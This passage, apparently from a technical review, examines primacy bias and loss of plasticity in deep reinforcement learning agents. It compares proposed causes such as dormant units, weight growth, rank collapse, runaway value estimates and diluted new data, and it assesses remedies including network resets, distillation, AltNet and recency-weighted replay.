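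Kang and colleagues also measured how well SAC's critic fitted data of different ages in humanoid-walk. Without resets, the critic fitted the buffer poorly even after millions of updates, which is closer to what Hussing and colleagues describe than to ordinary overfitting. With seven resets, the critic fitted better, but its errors on recent data still rose during training. Those errors were lower when the agent sampled old data less often and its network grew during training. This is some evidence that too much weight on old data was part of the problem, though the growing network could also have helped.

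A higher replay ratio multiplies all of these counts. Across ten control tasks, Nikishin and colleagues found that SAC's typical return fell as they raised the replay ratio:

| Updates per step | SAC's return without resets (interquartile mean) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 389–609 |
| 9 | 459 | 341–576 |
| 32 | 301 | 193–430 |
| 128 | 149 | 86–242 |
| 256 | 39 | 18–79 |

(The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results.)

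The trend is clear, but the drop from 1 update per step to 9 is well within the margin of error. The swap test used 9 updates per step, so the problem seems unusually severe on quadruped-run. On cheetah-run, SAC succeeded consistently even with 32. The researchers had also chosen the ten tasks because SAC needs a lot of training on them. At the default of one update per step, resets brought no benefit, so there was no sign of a primacy bias on average.

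The case against long n-step targets is weaker. To learn the value of an action, a critic can train on a target made up of the next n rewards plus its own estimate of what follows. A larger n makes the target depend less on the critic's estimate, which may be wrong, but also makes it noisier because it includes more chance events. Nikishin and colleagues expected that a network trained many times on a few noisy targets would learn the noise.

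They tested this by checking whether resets helped more when n was larger. For SPR, an agent that plays Atari games, resets made no difference at n = 3 and improved the score by up to 40% at n = 20. For SAC with 9 updates per step, the gain rose from about 40% at n = 1 to between 50% and 60% at n = 3 and n = 5. But with 32 updates per step, resets roughly doubled SAC's return at all three settings, with no upward trend. The gain is also an indirect measure of the primacy bias, since a reset can fix problems unrelated to early data.

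### Agents that learn a model of the world

A model-based agent trains a network, called a world model, to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and then practises on the predictions. In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) asked whether such agents also have a primacy bias. They noted that ordinary SAC fails with 20 agent updates per step, but MBPO, a model-based algorithm that trains a SAC agent inside its world model, works well with that many.

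Experiments in Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, varied the update rates of the agent and the world model separately. More updates to the agent improved performance until they reached 80 per step. Performance was far more sensitive to the world model's update rate, which is one per 250 steps by default. Doubling this rate made little difference, but raising it to five or ten times the default significantly reduced performance. Resetting the agent reduced performance, while resetting part of the world model improved it in three of four tasks.

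Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the data each network trains on. The agent learns from plentiful simulated experience, which its errors make more varied, while the world model learns from a much smaller set of real experience. If they are right, the bias appears in whichever network trains repeatedly on scarce data, which need not be the one that chooses the actions.

They also ran a version of the data swap. They saved the policy of an agent that had performed poorly because its world model got too many updates. They then trained a new agent with the same update rate, but filled its initial buffer using the saved policy rather than random actions. The new agent learned faster and reached a higher return, and its world model made smaller errors. This shows that a failed agent's behaviour can produce better training data than random actions. The experiment is weaker evidence than the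 original swap, because the new agent received fresh data from the old policy instead of the old buffer. It also covered only one task, with five runs.

### Wider uses of the term

Researchers have since applied the term to settings where the learner doesn't collect its own data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained simple image classifiers in two phases. Some networks trained first on images with random labels, and others on the real task. All of them then trained mainly on the real task until their performance levelled off. Small networks that had started with random labels ended up substantially less accurate than those that had started with the real task, even though they were large enough to learn it. In sufficiently large networks, the starting data hardly mattered. A primacy bias can therefore arise without feedback between behaviour and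 data, which is another reason to distinguish it from exploration lock-in.

Harwani and Zheng found a similar effect in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English text than models that began with English. This comparison is less controlled because the models that began with English also saw far more of it, but Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for the models to largely finish learning.

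Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, repeated the heavy-priming test on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The model trained 200 times on one small batch and then normally on the remaining data. Its performance in mathematics never recovered from the initial overtraining. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a model would also generate worse training data for itself, but this test didn't measure that. As with the four-legged robot, the initial training was far heavier than normal, since the standard procedure makes one update per batch.

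Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, use the term most broadly. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model earns a reward when its answer passes an automatic check, and they count everything the model learned in pretraining as early experience. In a small-scale version of this setup, they pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

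Nguyen and colleagues measured what the network could do by the chance that at least one of several attempts at an image is correct. This chance eventually fell in pretrained networks, whichever digits the second phase emphasized, but not in networks that started from random weights. The researchers attribute the decline to primacy bias. When the second phase emphasized the rare digits, the chance rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the common digits. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

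Exploration lock-in could produce the same delay. A network that has rarely seen a 7 will rarely guess 7, so it seldom receives the reward that would teach it to. A network with random weights doesn't start with this tendency. The two networks therefore differ both in how well they can learn and in which answers they try, the two factors that the data swap was meant to separate.

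## Why does a network trained on early data stop learning from later data?

When Nikishin and colleagues gave a failed agent's data to a fresh network, the fresh network learned from it, so something about the old network must have changed. Researchers call this change a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data or targets. They have proposed several causes, but these often appear in the same run, which makes it hard to tell a cause from a symptom.

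The most direct way to measure plasticity is to interrupt training and see how well the network learns something new. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current outputs. They then train it towards the shifted outputs for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes:

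plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A result near 1 means the network can still fit almost any new target, and a result near 0 means it can't. However, this test wouldn't detect a network that fits new data perfectly but generalizes badly from it.

### Inactive units

Many of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every input also gets a gradient of zero, so training can't easily revive it. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues scored each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer. They called a unit dormant if its score was at or below a chosen threshold.

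In DQN agents learning Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training, and it rose faster at higher replay ratios. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the labels were reshuffled. Dormant units also accumulated in an agent trained on a fixed set of recorded games, where its behaviour could not affect its data. They did not accumulate when the agent's changing value targets were replaced with fixed random ones. Dormancy therefore seems to come mainly from moving targets, and it doesn't require the loop between behaviour and data.

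It is less clear that dormant units cause a network to stop learning. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant units and trained it to copy the outputs of a successful agent. Its performance got worse, while a fresh network's steadily improved. The old network had clearly lost plasticity, but it differed from the fresh one in many ways besides its dormant units. Deleting dormant units during training didn't affect the agent's score, so they weren't contributing to it. Re-initializing them improved scores, especially at high replay ratios. This is the best evidence that dormancy is harmful, although fresh weights might also help for other reasons.

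Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset before they start to practise. On a simulated maze task, they gave agents between 250,000 and 2 million updates on the dataset. All the agents reached about the same score after this training, but those with more updates had fewer active units and improved less once they began practising. The link between active units and later improvement is only a correlation, since longer training changes much else in a network.

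A toy problem in the same paper comes closer to separating missing data from failed learning. The agent picks a point on a plane with two peaks of reward, and its dataset covers only the lower peak. After training on this dataset, the agent stayed near the lower peak even when it could practise. If exploration lock-in were the cause, expert data should have fixed the problem, but it brought only slow improvement. A fresh network trained to imitate the old policy started with roughly the same behaviour, but it left the lower peak and kept improving. In the original data swap, by contrast, the fresh network behaved differently from the start.

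### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during training, and this can slow learning even when no unit is dormant. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Doubling the weights then halves the gradient, and an update of a given size also produces half the relative change in the weights. The effective learning rate for plain gradient descent is therefore η/‖θ‖², where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the norm (size) of the weights. For optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, it is η/‖θ‖. If the weights grow tenfold, the effective rate falls by a factor of 100 for plain gradient descent and 10 for Adam. *SingularClip* (2026) treats this as a mechanism separate from dormancy that can eventually stall learning.

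In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the size of the weights matters in itself, and found that the size of the updates relative to the weights mattered instead. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117. Such networks usually memorize their training examples within a thousand steps but may begin to solve new examples only much later, a delayed improvement known as grokking. When Lyle and colleagues held the weights near their original size and used a high enough learning rate, the networks generalized quickly and consistently, although researchers often credit grokking to weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

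The weight norm alone is a poor measure of plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that dormant units get no gradient, so weight decay shrinks their weights unopposed. Small weights may therefore mean that much of the network is inactive. The paper also cites earlier work that found no monotone relationship between the final weight norm and plasticity.

### Fewer distinct features

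A layer may have 256 units whose outputs all rise and fall together. To measure this, researchers record the layer's outputs for many inputs in a matrix and calculate its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, which show how strongly the outputs vary along independent directions. One common definition of effective rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small number such as 0.01. If a layer of 256 units has an effective rank of 5, the network in effect describes every situation with about five numbers.

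In the milder priming tests by Hussing and colleagues, effective rank fell when the critic's value estimates grew out of control. Some agents regained their rank after seeing new data and went on to learn, but others, whose rank had dropped especially far, had trouble recovering. The researchers suspect that in the worst cases the policy had also collapsed, so the agent rarely saw anything new. If so, those agents had both a damaged network and exploration lock-in.

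Low rank isn't always a bad sign. In the addition task, networks often began to generalize just as the rank of some of their internal outputs fell. Rank and dormancy can also give conflicting results. *PRIME* (2026), a study of agents that control drones in emergency communication networks, compared a standard method with one that resets dormant units. The standard agents had 40–45% dormant units and an effective rank of 9 to 10, while the agents with resets had 10–18% dormant units and a rank of about 7. At least one of the two measures must be misleading here, and the paper attributes the higher rank to noise from dormant units.

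### Runaway value estimates

Hussing and colleagues argue that the critic's estimates of future reward grow so large that the agent must unlearn them before it can make progress. They offer this as an alternative to the idea that agents overfit their early data.

This can happen because a critic trains on its own estimates. It moves Q(s, a), its estimate for action a in situation s, towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

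Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The buffer contains r and s′, but the agent may never have tried a′ in s′. If it hasn't, the critic must extrapolate the value of a′ from other actions. The actor makes this worse because it favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to find those whose value the critic overestimates.

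Suppose that the true reward is always zero, and that the critic's estimate for the untried action is always 1.2 times its estimate for the recorded one, because both depend on the same weights. With γ = 0.99, training goes like this:

1. The estimate for the recorded action happens to start at 1, so the estimate for the untried action is 1.2.
2. The target for the recorded action is 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188, and training raises its estimate to that value.
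3. The shared weights raise the estimate for the untried action to 1.426, which makes the next target 1.411.

After 50 rounds, the estimate for the recorded action is about 5,500, although its true value is zero. Data on the untried action could break the cycle, because training would then fit the critic's estimate to what actually follows. As a safeguard, SAC already trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, but Hussing and colleagues found that this wasn't enough.

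They tested the explanation by changing one part at a time during priming. First, they added a penalty that kept the actor close to the recorded actions. The estimates grew much less but still became too large. This supports the idea that untried actions drive the problem.

They then changed the optimizer. Adam combines momentum, a running average of past gradients, with a second term that rescales each update using a running average of squared gradients. The runaway growth almost disappeared with momentum alone, but with rescaling alone it was even worse than with Adam. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It came from networks with smoother units, and the actor became unstable when they tried momentum alone in ReLU networks.

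In the most important test, Hussing and colleagues changed the critic itself. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of features, and they divided the feature vector by its length before this step. The estimate then can't exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector, so the critic can learn large values only by increasing those weights. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change started learning immediately, without a reset, even though its critic had trained on as little data and for as long as the critics that failed. If overfitting to that data were the main problem, it is hard to see why limiting the size of the features would solve it.

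The change also helped in normal training. On 15 control tasks, normalized agents did much better than standard SAC without resets, at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates, they did about as well on average as standard agents with resets and 32 updates. On the especially difficult simulated-dog tasks, standard SAC with resets did no better than random actions. Normalized agents did well there with only one update per step, so values can apparently grow out of control even without heavy replay.

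Even with normalization, going from 8 to 32 updates per step reduced performance slightly. Resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance, and resetting both the actor and the critic worked best on average. The researchers don't know what goes wrong in the actor. In the hopper-hop task, they suspect that using the lower of two critics' estimates made the agent too pessimistic to explore well. A normalized agent with a single critic didn't get stuck in that task, but this worked in only a few environments.

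Hussing and colleagues suggest that value estimates diverge because the data cover too few of the possible actions, rather than because the data are early. If so, the agent's behaviour would matter after all, since an agent that tries fewer actions leaves its critic to estimate the values of more actions without data.

### Fitting new data with old features

Lyle and colleagues propose a different explanation for primacy bias, in which the network can still fit new data but does so with the features it learned from early data. Theorists call this kind of training the lazy regime.

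Let θ₀ be the network's weights when a new phase of training begins. If the weights move only a little from there, a first-order expansion describes the network's output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇θ f(x; θ₀) depends on the input x but stays fixed during training. Its entries act as ready-made features, and training only adjusts the weight on each one, as in linear regression. A network is in the lazy regime when this linear approximation holds throughout training. Otherwise, it is in the rich, or feature-learning, regime, where the features themselves change.

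In the lazy regime, a gradient step on one example x′ changes the output for another example x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x; θ₀) · ∇θ f(x′; θ₀)

This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. The standard theory assumes θ₀ is random, but in a network that has already trained on early data, θ₀ reflects that data. Suppose the mouse's network learned from its first mazes to tell corridors apart by wall colour but not by smell. K will be large for two corridors of the same colour, so after the mouse finds cheese in one, the network will also raise its estimate for the other. With enough training it can learn the right value for every corridor the mouse has visited, but it will still estimate the values of corridors in new mazes by their colour.

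Lyle and colleagues tested whether a layer's features were changing by measuring, before and after a stretch of training, how similar its outputs were for different inputs and which units each input activated. In the addition task, even after several hundred thousand steps of training at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 changed the features and led to generalization, while raising it to 0.001 did neither.

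An experiment with image classifiers more closely resembles primacy bias. Researchers trained networks first on 10%, 50% or all of the images, and then on the whole set. Networks that start with a small subset usually end up less accurate. When the researchers limited the growth of the weights and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, final accuracy no longer depended on the size of the first subset. Without the limit on the weights, updates of similar size changed the features much less in the second phase, and the accuracy gap remained.

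These experiments are interventions, so they show more than a correlation, but they don't isolate the effect of changing features because a higher learning rate has other effects too. Changing features also isn't always enough for generalization. When the researchers added layer normalization to the transformers, a high effective learning rate no longer produced generalization until they also limited the size of certain internal inputs.

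The evidence from reinforcement learning is more indirect. Atari agents trained at four times the usual replay ratio scored much higher when the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell early in training and then stayed low. At a lower replay ratio, this schedule did about as well as a single gradual decrease. Lyle and colleagues report scores but not how much the agents' features changed, so the results don't show directly that the agents had been in the lazy regime. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* builds on this account in a study of language models.

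The lazy-regime and runaway-value explanations predict different failures. A lazy network should fit its training data well but generalize badly, whereas the critics that Hussing and colleagues studied gave wildly wrong values even for data they had trained on. Both explanations could be right, but for different agents or for different stages of the same agent's training.

### New data with too little influence

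*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses theory to identify two possible causes of the problem. The first is a loss of rank in the matrix of K values for all pairs of training examples. In a large enough network with random weights, this matrix has full rank with probability 1, which helps to ensure that gradient descent can fit any targets. But a reinforcement learning agent starts each round of learning from the weights that the last round produced, so full rank is no longer guaranteed, though the theory doesn't show that rank will collapse.

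The other cause is simple dilution. Suppose that a critic has fitted its buffer as well as it can, so that its gradient on the old data is zero. The agent then adds its k-th episode. The new episode makes up 1/k of the data, and the gradient at the start of the next round is

(1/k) × (gradient from the new episode) + (effect of changes in the targets)

By episode k, new experience has only 1/k of the influence it would have alone, or a thousandth by the thousandth episode. But the gradient shrinks by this much only if the targets stay the same. In the setting that Wu and colleagues analyse, they do so only for the last step of an episode, where there is no future reward to estimate. Adam's rescaling of gradients should also offset part of the shrinkage. This dilution of new experience comes from how the agent averages over its data, so it would affect an undamaged network too.

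One experiment tested whether the age of the data matters by changing how often a SAC agent sampled data of different ages on humanoid-run, a task in which a simulated human learns to run. When the agent sampled old data more often, its gradients were smaller, fewer units received a useful gradient, and it received less reward than with uniform sampling. Favouring recent data had the opposite effects. The age of the data therefore matters, but this may be partly because recent data include more of the situations that the current policy encounters.

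### Separating the causes

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes some SAC agents that had one supposed cause of failure, rank collapse, without another, runaway value estimates. The agents had unusually large critics and no normalization. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the critic's last hidden layer lost rank early in training, and more than three quarters of its units were dormant. Yet with 16 updates per step, the agents' return was still rising after 60,000 steps, and their value estimates stayed within bounds.

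On Walker2d, a walking task, value estimates did grow out of control. With 4 updates per step, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds were stopped automatically within 80,000 steps. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the estimates grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In 78% of comparable pairs of runs, the one with faster early growth was stopped first, and on another task, Ant, the figure was 98%. The share of dormant units predicted these failures no better than chance.

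These results distinguish dormancy from runaway values, but they don't show that dormancy is harmless. Periodically resetting the critic improved the HalfCheetah agents in all six paired comparisons. One HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps ended with less than half its best return, and its value estimates had grown considerably by then.

Falling rank is harder to separate from runaway value estimates. A drop in rank after learning had begun predicted failure about as well as early value growth did. Rank fell noticeably in 14 of the 24 runs that the researchers logged more closely, typically about 500 steps after the value estimates began to climb. This order suggests that falling rank is a consequence of the climbing estimates, but the experiments didn't change rank on its own, so the evidence is only correlational.

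Bu and colleagues also tested layer normalization on Walker2d. None of the 32 normalized runs hit the stop, compared with 17 of the 32 standard runs with the same seeds. But normalization reduced value growth, dormancy and rank loss together, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered. In the 15 pairs where neither run hit the stop, the normalized agents earned only about a third as much as the standard ones. Critic size and batch size also mattered. With both at standard settings, none of 24 Walker2d runs hit the stop within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step.

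Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity and value estimates in the same agents. They trained SAC on three tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations. Noise that averages to zero should do little lasting harm to an agent that weights all its data equally, but an agent that relies too much on early data might learn the noise in it.

On quadruped-run, most agents that did no better than random had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noise made this more common. Standard agents' value estimates also diverged under strong noise. On humanoid-walk, agents lost some plasticity without a comparable rise in their value estimates. Layer normalization mainly prevented value divergence and still allowed some loss of plasticity. The two problems can therefore occur separately, though value divergence may cause some of the worst losses of plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues also used quadruped-run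 for heavy priming and the data swap, so value divergence may explain much of what they saw.

Losing plasticity doesn't always hurt an agent. On walker-run, the easiest of the three tasks, agents with less plasticity did slightly better. A network may not need much more plasticity once it has learned what it needs for a task. Noise increased plasticity on walker-run, perhaps because it kept agents from settling on simple behaviour early in training.

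Bordne and Biedenkapp didn't directly test whether agents were overfitting noisy early data, but found that plasticity fell most at the start of training, when the agent has little data and updates on it heavily. Dilution matters later in training. Wu and colleagues found that favouring recent data helped mainly in the middle and late stages, once the buffer held a lot of old experience.

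## How do resets work, and what do newer remedies do?

Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting part or all of an agent's network to random weights, then continuing training with the same replay buffer. The fresh weights have none of the damage that the old ones picked up in training. Resets help a great deal when an agent trains heavily on its data, but they also cause a temporary drop in performance. Much of the later work is about getting the benefit without the drop.

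### The procedure

For an agent with a replay buffer, a reset works like this:

1. The agent trains normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. The algorithm replaces the weights of the chosen layers with new random ones.
3. It also re-initializes any target networks, which are slow-moving copies of the critic that supply its training targets. Otherwise the old critic's estimates would go on teaching the new one.
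4. It clears the optimizer's running averages for those weights.
5. The agent goes straight back to acting and training, with the new network choosing its actions and the old buffer supplying its data.

Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC's networks completely every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, they reset the last three of seven layers at the same interval. For SPR, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps.

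Performance falls sharply after a reset and then recovers. On cheetah-run, with 32 updates per step, SAC regained its old level within a few thousand steps. At that rate, an agent makes 96,000 updates in 3,000 steps, almost as many as ruined the agent in the heavy-priming test. But the reset agent has at least 200,000 data points to train on, while the primed agent had only 100.

The recovery depends on the buffer. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch every time. They suggest that the buffer serves as a model of the world, which the agent keeps when it forgets its learned behavior.

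### The 2022 results

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. It scales the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Resets raised SPR's interquartile mean from 0.380 to 0.478. Scores rose in 18 games and fell in eight. The plain average rose much more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but about half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down.

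On the DeepMind Control Suite, resets raised SAC's interquartile mean from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762. These figures compare the best settings for each version. SAC did best without resets at one update per step and best with resets at nine, so the better score also took nine times as many updates. The confidence intervals of the two SAC scores overlap. At equal replay ratios, the gain depends heavily on how hard the agent trains:

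| Updates per step | SAC's return with resets (interquartile mean) | Difference from SAC without resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | −20% |
| 9 | 628 | +37% |
| 32 | 651 | +116% |
| 128 | 584 | +292% |
| 256 | 520 | about 13 times as high |

Resets therefore did more to prevent a collapse at high replay ratios than to raise the best achievable score. The drop in score from resetting at one update per step is within the margin of error. If it is real, one likely reason is that each new network gets only 200,000 updates before the next reset, compared with 6.4 million at 32 updates per step.

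Standard remedies for overfitting did not have the same effect. SAC scored 501 without them, 412 with L2 regularization, and 219 with dropout, which switches off random units during training. DrQ also did worse with either method.

Resets also rescued agents whose value estimates had grown out of control. In one walker-stand run, DrQ's critic severely overestimated the value of its actions and the agent earned almost nothing, while a version with resets learned a nearly optimal policy. Nikishin and colleagues report that ordinary training can't bring such estimates back to normal even after hundreds of thousands of steps. A reset discards these estimates along with dormant units, large weights and features overfitted to early data, so its success is poor evidence for any one explanation of why agents stop learning.

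### Which parts matter

How much of the network to reset depends on the task. Resetting all of SPR's network clearly hurt its performance, and resetting only the last layer worked slightly better than resetting the last two. DrQ did slightly better with three layers reset than with one. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that Atari agents lose more in a reset because much of what they have learned is in the features that process the screen. SAC's control tasks supply positions and speeds directly, so SAC can relearn everything quickly.

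In DrQ, resetting the critic mattered most, but resetting the actor as well was the most reliable choice. Re-initializing a random half of the weights did no better than resetting the last layers, and sometimes did worse. Clearing Adam's two moving averages made almost no difference, because they mostly reflect only about the last 10 and 1,000 updates, respectively. Restoring the network's original weights worked about as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not an unlucky initialization.

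The first reset usually brought most of the benefit. On some tasks one was enough, while others needed resets throughout training. The researchers recommend three to ten resets per run.

### More updates, more resets

If every update uses up some of a network's ability to learn, an agent with a higher replay ratio (more updates per environment step) should need resets sooner. In 2023, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues showed in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that resets let agents benefit from about ten times the usual number of updates. They scheduled resets by the number of updates instead of the number of environment steps. They argue that a high replay ratio exhausts the network's ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data, and that frequent resets restore that ability.

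Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, resets every 40,000 updates. That means every 20,000 steps at two updates per step, and every 2,500 at 16. It resets the later layers completely but moves the convolutional layers, which process the image, only 20% of the way towards random weights:

θ ← 0.8θ + 0.2φ

Shrink and perturb combines the current weights, θ, with a fresh random set, φ, so the layers keep some of what they have learned.

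The SAC version resets everything except the stored data. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) points out that training immediately after a reset is therefore close to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. D'Oro (2023) reports in an online summary that an agent can do some of its updates offline, but that even a tiny amount of newly collected data matters. This agrees with the tandem experiments, in which a network that never acted for itself learned badly.

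*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) turned SR-SPR into an agent called BBF, which has a much larger network and stronger resets. Each reset moves the convolutional layers 50% of the way towards random weights. BBF then learns from 10-step targets, which make learning faster but are less accurate in the long run, and shortens them to 3 steps over the next 10,000 updates. It scored above human level on Atari 100k, with an interquartile mean about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR's at every replay ratio tested. BBF differs from SR-SPR in many ways, but removing individual components showed that both the resets and their greater strength helped.

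The same experiments showed two limits of the earlier recipe. SR-SPR's performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network. Its lead over ordinary SPR also faded when they trained for a million steps instead of 100,000, at two updates per step. At that replay ratio, SR-SPR's changes may have sped up early learning without improving the agent's final performance.

### Learning from the old network

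An on-policy agent discards its data soon after using them, so a reset leaves it with nothing to relearn from. Two years before the paper on primacy bias, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had solved this problem by letting the old network teach the new one. Their method, ITER, repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy and a value function in the usual way.
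2. Create a fresh student network and train it to match the old network's action probabilities and value estimates. The student also learns from reward, and the weight on imitation fades to zero by the end of this step.
3. Replace the old network with the student and go back to step 1.

The student can learn from the same batches of experience as its teacher, so the method needs no extra data from the environment.

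A copy can be better than the original network, and Igl and colleagues explain why with an experiment on image classifiers. For the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes through the data, they trained networks on wrong labels, on random labels that kept changing, or on only part of the dataset. The networks eventually fitted the correct training data almost perfectly, but they stayed less accurate on new images than normally trained networks. A fresh network that learned only to copy such a network's answers on the training images was as accurate on new images as a normally trained one. The old network's answers were good, but its features generalized badly, and the fresh network learned the answers without inheriting the features.

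Features from early training did the most harm when they were moderately useful. In a two-phase version of the experiment, features that supported about 60% accuracy on the final task did considerable damage, while those that supported only about 30% did little. The network probably built on features that were good enough to reuse and replaced those that weren't. Dormant units can't easily explain this pattern, since the networks with the least useful early training recovered well.

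Igl and colleagues then added ITER to PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and trained agents on 500 levels of each of six video games. ITER improved the average score on new levels and also improved a stronger baseline built for generalization. In the game Climber, the score rose on new levels but not on training levels. This is what one would expect if the student behaves like its teacher in familiar situations but has better features.

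*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) also uses two networks, but the new one learns from the old one's experience instead of its outputs. One network acts while the other trains on the resulting data. At fixed intervals, the acting network is reset and becomes the learner, and the other starts acting. A newly reset network therefore has time to train before it acts, which avoids the usual drop in performance after a reset.

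AltNet was tested with SAC on four control tasks, at one and four updates per step, with ten runs each. Agents were scored by their average return over all of training, so any drop after a reset lowered the score. AltNet scored 38% higher than plain SAC, 12% higher than SAC with standard resets, and 6% higher than an ensemble method that resets one network at a time but can still let a newly reset one act. At four updates per step, there was only one task where AltNet's confidence interval did not overlap the one for standard resets. At both one and four updates per step, that task was also the only one where AltNet's interval did not overlap the ensemble's. The gain over plain SAC is therefore much better established than the gain over other kinds of reset.

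A version of AltNet with the same total number of weights as plain SAC did about as well as the full-size version, so AltNet's advantage didn't come from having more weights. It did depend on old data, since performance fell noticeably when Maheshwari and colleagues limited the replay buffer to the latest 400,000 steps. Performance also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps.

Another experiment combined AltNet with PPO, which has no replay buffer, to train a simulated four-legged robot for 10 million steps. Plain PPO reached a moderate level and then declined. PPO with standard resets collapsed after each reset because it had no stored experience to relearn from. AltNet earned nearly twice as much reward as plain PPO and maintained its performance, because the learning network trained on the acting network's new experience.

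### Smaller, more selective resets

Another way to avoid a sudden drop is to change only part of the network, or to change it only slightly. Some methods fully re-initialize units that look inactive and leave the rest alone. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that even this is too abrupt. Their method regularly moves every unit's incoming weights towards random values, by a fraction that depends on how useful the unit seems:

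r = ρ · min(2σ(−κ(u − 1)), 1)

The usefulness u is the average size of the gradient on the unit's incoming weights, divided by the average for its layer. σ is the logistic curve, κ sets how sharply the method distinguishes between units, and ρ is the largest permitted change. With the usual settings, κ = 16 and ρ = 0.015, a unit at or below its layer's average moves 1.5% of the way towards random weights. A unit 10% above average moves about 0.5%, and one 25% above average moves about 0.05%. The method also shrinks the unit's outgoing weights by the same fraction.

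The main test used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot for 400 million steps, with the friction of the ground changing every 20 million. McCutcheon and colleagues defined a collapse as a fall in return of at least 8,000 that lasted 4 million steps. None of the 15 runs with their method collapsed, while every other method collapsed at least once. With a threshold of 4,000, the ordinary optimizer and the methods that fully reset units each collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, two of those methods had no collapses either, although an agent whose return stays low can't fall that far.

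On a sequence of simple Atari-like games, the method's final score was 52.3, compared with 15.0 for the next best method, but there were only five runs and the scores varied widely. The method showed no clear advantage on single, unchanging tasks. These results concern agents that must adapt to repeated changes, so they provide little evidence about early experience in particular. The comparison also did not include resets of the whole network.

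### Changing which data the agent trains on

A reset gives the agent a new network but doesn't change how it samples its buffer. Kang and colleagues argue that old data therefore continue to dominate training. The sampling formula given earlier shows how far this is true for an agent that draws β samples per step and resets every 200,000 steps. By the first reset, the agent has drawn its first data point about 12.8β times. Between the first and second resets, the new network trains on that point only about 0.69β times, as often as on any other point from before the reset.

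The reset thus removes the extreme emphasis on the first few steps, but data from before the reset still make up about 69% of what the new network trains on before the next reset. After the fourth reset, at step 800,000, their share is about 89%. Resetting more often doesn't correct this imbalance, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can make primacy bias worse, because shorter intervals often go with higher replay ratios.

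Their forget-and-grow method samples data less often as it ages and enlarges the critic during training. In the humanoid-walk experiment described earlier, the critic started with three layers after each reset, then gained two after 50,000 updates and two more after 200,000. The baseline was SAC with resets and prioritized replay, which favours data that the critic predicts badly. Forgetting and growth each contributed to the better fit on recent data.

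Wu and colleagues also favour recent data, but they leave the network unchanged. Their method, sample weight decay, gives each data point the weight

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

and samples it in proportion to that weight. If T is 500,000 steps and w_min is 0.1, for example, a new data point has a weight of 1, one from 250,000 steps ago has 0.5, and anything older than 450,000 steps has 0.1. Old data lose influence but never disappear.

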